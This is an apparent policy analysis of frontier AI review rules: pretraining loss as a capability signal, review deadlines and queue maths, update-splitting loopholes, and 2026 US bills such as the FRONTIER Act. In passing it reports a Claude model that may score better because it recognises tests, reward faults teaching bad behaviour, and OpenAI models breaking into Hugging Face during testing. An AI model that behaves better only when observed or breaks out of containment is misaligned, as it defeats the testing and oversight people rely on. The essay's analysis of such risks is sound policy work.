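Outsiders would have to guess less if labs regularly published comparable figures for unreleased models. Pachocki's preferred measure, pretraining loss, is useful here because a lab can calculate it before post-training or review begins. Kaplan agrees that loss helps predict how strong a model will be, but gives three reasons, detailed in 机器之心, not to base limits on it alone.

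Loss doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had a loss of 0.902. The three models scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit based on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. A forecaster who used loss alone would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4o and o3.

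Because customers don't pay for low loss, a lab can also make its loss look worse with almost no sacrifice, for instance by changing how it adjusts the learning rate near the end of training. But to lower its score on a broad capability index, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

Finally, a limit on pretraining could push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Kaplan thinks this may be more dangerous, because faults in the rewards can teach a model bad behaviour. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining scored better in automated tests for misalignment, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have scored better partly because it behaves better when observed.

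Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after post-training and tests of whether models can evade monitoring. Kaplan would also track how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Embedded evaluators would test internal models directly. Forecasters would then have an early figure and a more reliable later one, if the companies let the evaluators publish both with dates.

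Comparisons between companies would still be difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which makes each piece easier to predict and lowers Anthropic's loss per piece. OpenAI also measured its loss on its own private code. Until labs agree on a common text and unit, forecasters can use each company's loss curve to follow its progress, but not to tell which company is ahead.

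## Which review rules keep jumps small?

Public capability jumps stay small when developers can release all versions in the order they froze them and have no reason to save up improvements. The table compares how six rules affect jump size and three other outcomes. Each row describes what would change if lawmakers added only that rule to a compulsory review with no time limit, in which testers take one model at a time.

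| Rule | Jump size | Internal–public gap | Depth of testing | Warning to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel review with a fixed time limit | Smaller, with enough testers | Smaller | Shallower in busy months | Release dates become easier to predict |
| Release if the reviewer misses the limit | Smaller | Smaller | Shallowest when testers are busiest | No full results for unfinished reviews |
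| Testing that begins during training | Little change | Smaller | Deeper, but partly on unfinished versions | Earlier for testers only |
| Lighter review for small changes | Smaller | Smaller | Shallower for each update | Little change |
| Publication of results before release | No change | No change if testers publish during the review | Outsiders can check the work | Much better |
| Review of internal use as well as release | No change unless it slows research | Smaller only if the lab has to wait | Covers earlier risks, with more work for the same staff | Little change without publication |

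### Three proposals

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, examines provision by provision a blueprint for a federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026. Under the blueprint, once CAISI had enough staff, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend repairs but could not block a release. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers could share the model with other testers before or during CAISI's review, so the reviews could run in parallel.

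In a memo from the think tank Third Way, Sexton proposes a stricter system in which an independent body decides whether each new frontier model is safe to release. A model that fails would stay off the market, though any block would be temporary. Testing would run throughout development and continue after release. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first.

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) suggests that developers voluntarily let CAISI test models with materially new capabilities for two or three weeks before general release. Ball and Frazier considered three laws that the president might use to make testing compulsory and found none suitable. The most plausible, the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets the president make companies put defence contracts first, but it gives no clear power to make them hand over a model for inspection.

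| | OpenAI's blueprint | Third Way | Ball and Frazier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is review compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the reviewer stop a release? | No | Yes | No |
| Time limit | Set by law, then automatic release | On decisions to block, not on reviews | Two or three weeks |
| Small changes | Exempt below a threshold | Not addressed | Exempt unless they add new capabilities |
| Internal use | Periodic outside assessments | Testing throughout development | Not covered |

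The voluntary route would hardly affect the size of jumps. At 1.2 ECI points a month, a wait of two or three weeks adds between half a point and a point to the gap between internal and public models. The two compulsory schemes could affect jumps more, depending mainly on what happens when testers run late or find a problem.

### What happens when the reviewer is late?

A time limit on review prevents a backlog. It also makes it harder for a later version to finish review before an earlier one, because review delays can't differ by more than the limit.

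The protection is weaker for a developer that releases models in quick succession. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 12 days apart. Suppose it had also frozen them 12 days apart, and reviewers had needed 30 days for Opus 4.8 and 10 for Fable 5. Fable 5 would have come out first, and customers would have seen one jump of 6.6 ECI points instead of jumps of 1.8 and 4.8. Making every review last 30 days would prevent this, but models that are easy to review would then wait as long as hard ones.

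Khan's main objection to OpenAI's deadline is that it "binds least when capacity is thinnest". She suggests matching CAISI's funding to the workload, or giving it a limited extension instead of releasing the model automatically. The random queue used earlier for backlogs gives a rough idea of how much each would help. If testers drop a model once its time runs out, the share of models that come out before their review is complete is

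(*μ* − *λ*)/(*μe*<sup>(*μ* − *λ*)*τ*</sup> − *λ*)

where *λ* is the number of submissions a month, *μ* the number of reviews the testers could finish and *τ* the time limit in months. With 2.5 submissions a month, the results are as follows.

| Reviews testers could finish in a month | Unfinished with a one-month limit | Unfinished with a two-month limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 9% |
| 6 | 2% | Under 0.1% |

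Doubling the number of testers helps more than doubling the review time, and it doesn't make the public wait longer. If submissions rose to 5 a month and capacity stayed at 3, the share of reviews left unfinished under a one-month limit would rise to 44%.

The unfinished fifth of reviews may run long because testers have found something worrying or have to build a new test. Automatic release therefore works worst for the models that most need review. A better default might be to release a model on time unless testers can name a specific concern, in which case they get a short extension.

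The law also has to say when the review period starts. If it starts when the developer hands over the model, testers lose part of it to the usage limits that evaluators described to Axios. Starting it when testers have the access they need would be fairer, although they might then be tempted to ask for too much access.

### Testing during training and internal use

Some evaluators want outside testing during training instead of just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios. He thinks a smart misaligned model would already do harm during training or the developer's own tests.

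Early testing shortens the delay before release, but it doesn't reduce the testers' work and can add to it. Suppose a review takes 30 days, and testers can do 18 days of it on copies saved during training. The developer then waits only 12 days after freezing the final version, which cuts the internal–public gap by about 0.7 ECI points at the recent rate of progress. But testers may have to repeat some tests because the model has changed. If repeats add five days and a single team is already fully occupied, it can finish a model only every 35 days instead of every 30, and jumps would grow by about a sixth.

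Reviewing internal use doesn't necessarily shrink the gap. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use about every three months. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess both internal use and release, and to report at least every six months. Neither requirement would make a lab wait before using a new model, and a six-monthly report could describe models the lab has already replaced several times.

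According to Sexton, the bill requires an outside assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then restrict or suspend the model, even during development. But Sexton points out that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model is released to the public, whether to block it.

A rule would have to delay internal use to shrink the gap between internal use and public release, as the proposed waiting periods would. The delay could also make later jumps smaller, because slower research leaves less improvement to release each time.

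### Earlier warning without a longer wait

Publishing test results gives outsiders time to prepare only if it happens well before release. The FRONTIER Act would require a public report on each new model "before, or concurrently with" its release, so a developer could publish on the same day and give no warning. If the developer first shares the model confidentially for security reasons, it can give the report to the Commerce Department and postpone publication until the general release. A bank in the confidential group might then have weeks to prepare, while a school outside it would have none. OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to publish CAISI's findings and their own response, but sets no date.

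A stronger rule might require developers to publish the main test results two weeks before release. Testers often have most of their scores while the developer is still making repairs, so this need not lengthen the review. Even if it added two weeks to every review, jumps wouldn't grow as long as testers could start on the next model in the meantime. Rivals and attackers would also learn sooner what the model could do, but developers could reduce that risk by publishing scores without the methods.

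Ball and Frazier would send the warning to defenders. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA could then pay for vulnerability checks and network protection from an existing emergency fund, if its director judged that a specific, significant incident was likely to occur imminently. Their plan needs no new law, but two or three weeks is very little time to repair anything, as Commey's example showed.

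### Can a developer avoid review by splitting an advance?

OpenAI's blueprint calls for "clear thresholds for when subsequent model versions require reevaluation", so that developers can keep releasing small updates. Suppose a law requires a 30-day review for any update more than 4 ECI points above the last public version, and a one-week check for any other update. A developer with a finished model 12 points above its public one would need the 30-day review to release it.

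If the developer submits the finished model, the public gets all 12 points after 30 days. The developer could instead submit three versions, each 4 points better than the last, sending in each one as soon as the previous one comes out. All 12 points would then be public after 21 days, with no full review. The developer might not need to train three versions, because it could limit how long the finished model may reason or which tools it may use, and loosen those limits each week.

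This defeats the review, because no tester fully examines the finished model. The steps are smaller, but they may come too fast to help much. A hospital that can adapt to one point a week would be 12 points behind after the single release. With three releases a week apart, it would still be 10 points behind after the last one, but with four weeks between releases it would never be more than 4 points behind. A rule meant to help people adapt therefore needs a minimum time between updates as well as a limit on their size.

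Lawmakers could close the loophole by measuring each update against the last fully reviewed version. The first 4-point update would get a quick check, but the second would be 8 points above the reviewed version and need a full 30-day review. The third would be within 4 points of the second and get a quick check. The whole series would take 44 days, two weeks longer than a single review of the finished model, so the developer would again have a reason to save up its improvements.

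A combination works better. The developer submits the finished model for full review on the first day and releases one 4-point update while waiting for the result.

| What the developer does | Days until all 12 points are public | Largest jump | Full review of the finished model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits the finished model | 30 | 12 | Yes |
| Splits it, measured from the last public version | 21 | 4 | No |
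| Splits it, measured from the last fully reviewed version | 44 | 4 | No |
| Submits it and releases one small update meanwhile | 30 | 8 | Yes |

The combination doesn't produce the smallest jumps, but it lets testers see the strongest model first and gives the developer no reason to hide it. An agreed plan for later updates, like the ones the FDA accepts for AI-enabled medical devices, could specify which small changes need only a quick check.

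A large gain in hacking may barely raise the ECI, so each quick check would have to cover the dangerous skills separately, whatever the size of the overall gain.

The FRONTIER Act leaves most of the rules that affect jump size undecided. It requires a new public report after a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Its examples include adding a feature and releasing the model's weights, but the definition doesn't include how much the model has improved. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the criteria. Developers couldn't avoid coverage by moving some training into later fine-tuning, because the bill adds the computing power used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run when deciding whether it covers a model.

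### What has Congress done?

Congress has not enacted any of these proposals, and federal review was still voluntary in December 2026. OpenAI's blueprint and Third Way's memo are recommendations, not bills. The executive order of 2 June is closest to Ball and Frazier's proposal, published four weeks earlier. Both are voluntary and time-limited, but the order's 30-day period comes before trusted-partner access rather than general release.

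The FRONTIER Act was still awaiting a House committee vote in late August. Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

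Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill in September that would give the government a stronger power, to block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the tests. A separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Department of Energy to test models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in mid-September and said President Trump still opposed regulation.

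Even a bill that passed soon would take time to work. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department would have until the end of June 2027 to write the rules for licensing outside assessors. The largest developers could then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. At 14 ECI points a year, the public frontier would rise by 21 points between January 2027 and mid-2028.

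### When is a larger jump worth accepting?

Small steps help when people can learn from mistakes and repair the damage, but they help much less with a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Reaching that ability in two steps instead of one doesn't make the model safe to release, and neither does a deadline. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's blueprint, which relies on publicity before a release and legal liability afterwards. Publishing testers' warnings doesn't stop a release, and liability can't undo a catastrophe.

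A hold may therefore be worth a larger jump later. Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 1% chance of a disaster 100 times as harmful as all the disruption from the larger jump. Waiting until safeguards remove that risk would then prevent as much expected harm as it causes, and a pandemic could be far more than 100 times as harmful.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. He proposes compulsory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He would let the government block or reverse a release only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, and he would add protections against political favouritism. Sexton gives a reason to worry about favouritism. The government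 took Fable 5 offline, even though he thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities.

Blocking a release works best against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where most of the danger comes from people outside the lab. It does little to reduce the risks from loss of control and automated research if training and internal use continue.

The right to go to court may do little to shorten a hold. A case could easily last longer than the roughly seven weeks that a leading model usually stays ahead. The developer might then abandon the blocked model and submit a stronger successor, which would make the eventual jump larger.

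A developer can keep the eventual jump smaller by holding back only the dangerous ability, or by releasing weaker models in the meantime. Anthropic did both in 2026, using safeguards on Fable 5 and making two Opus releases before it.
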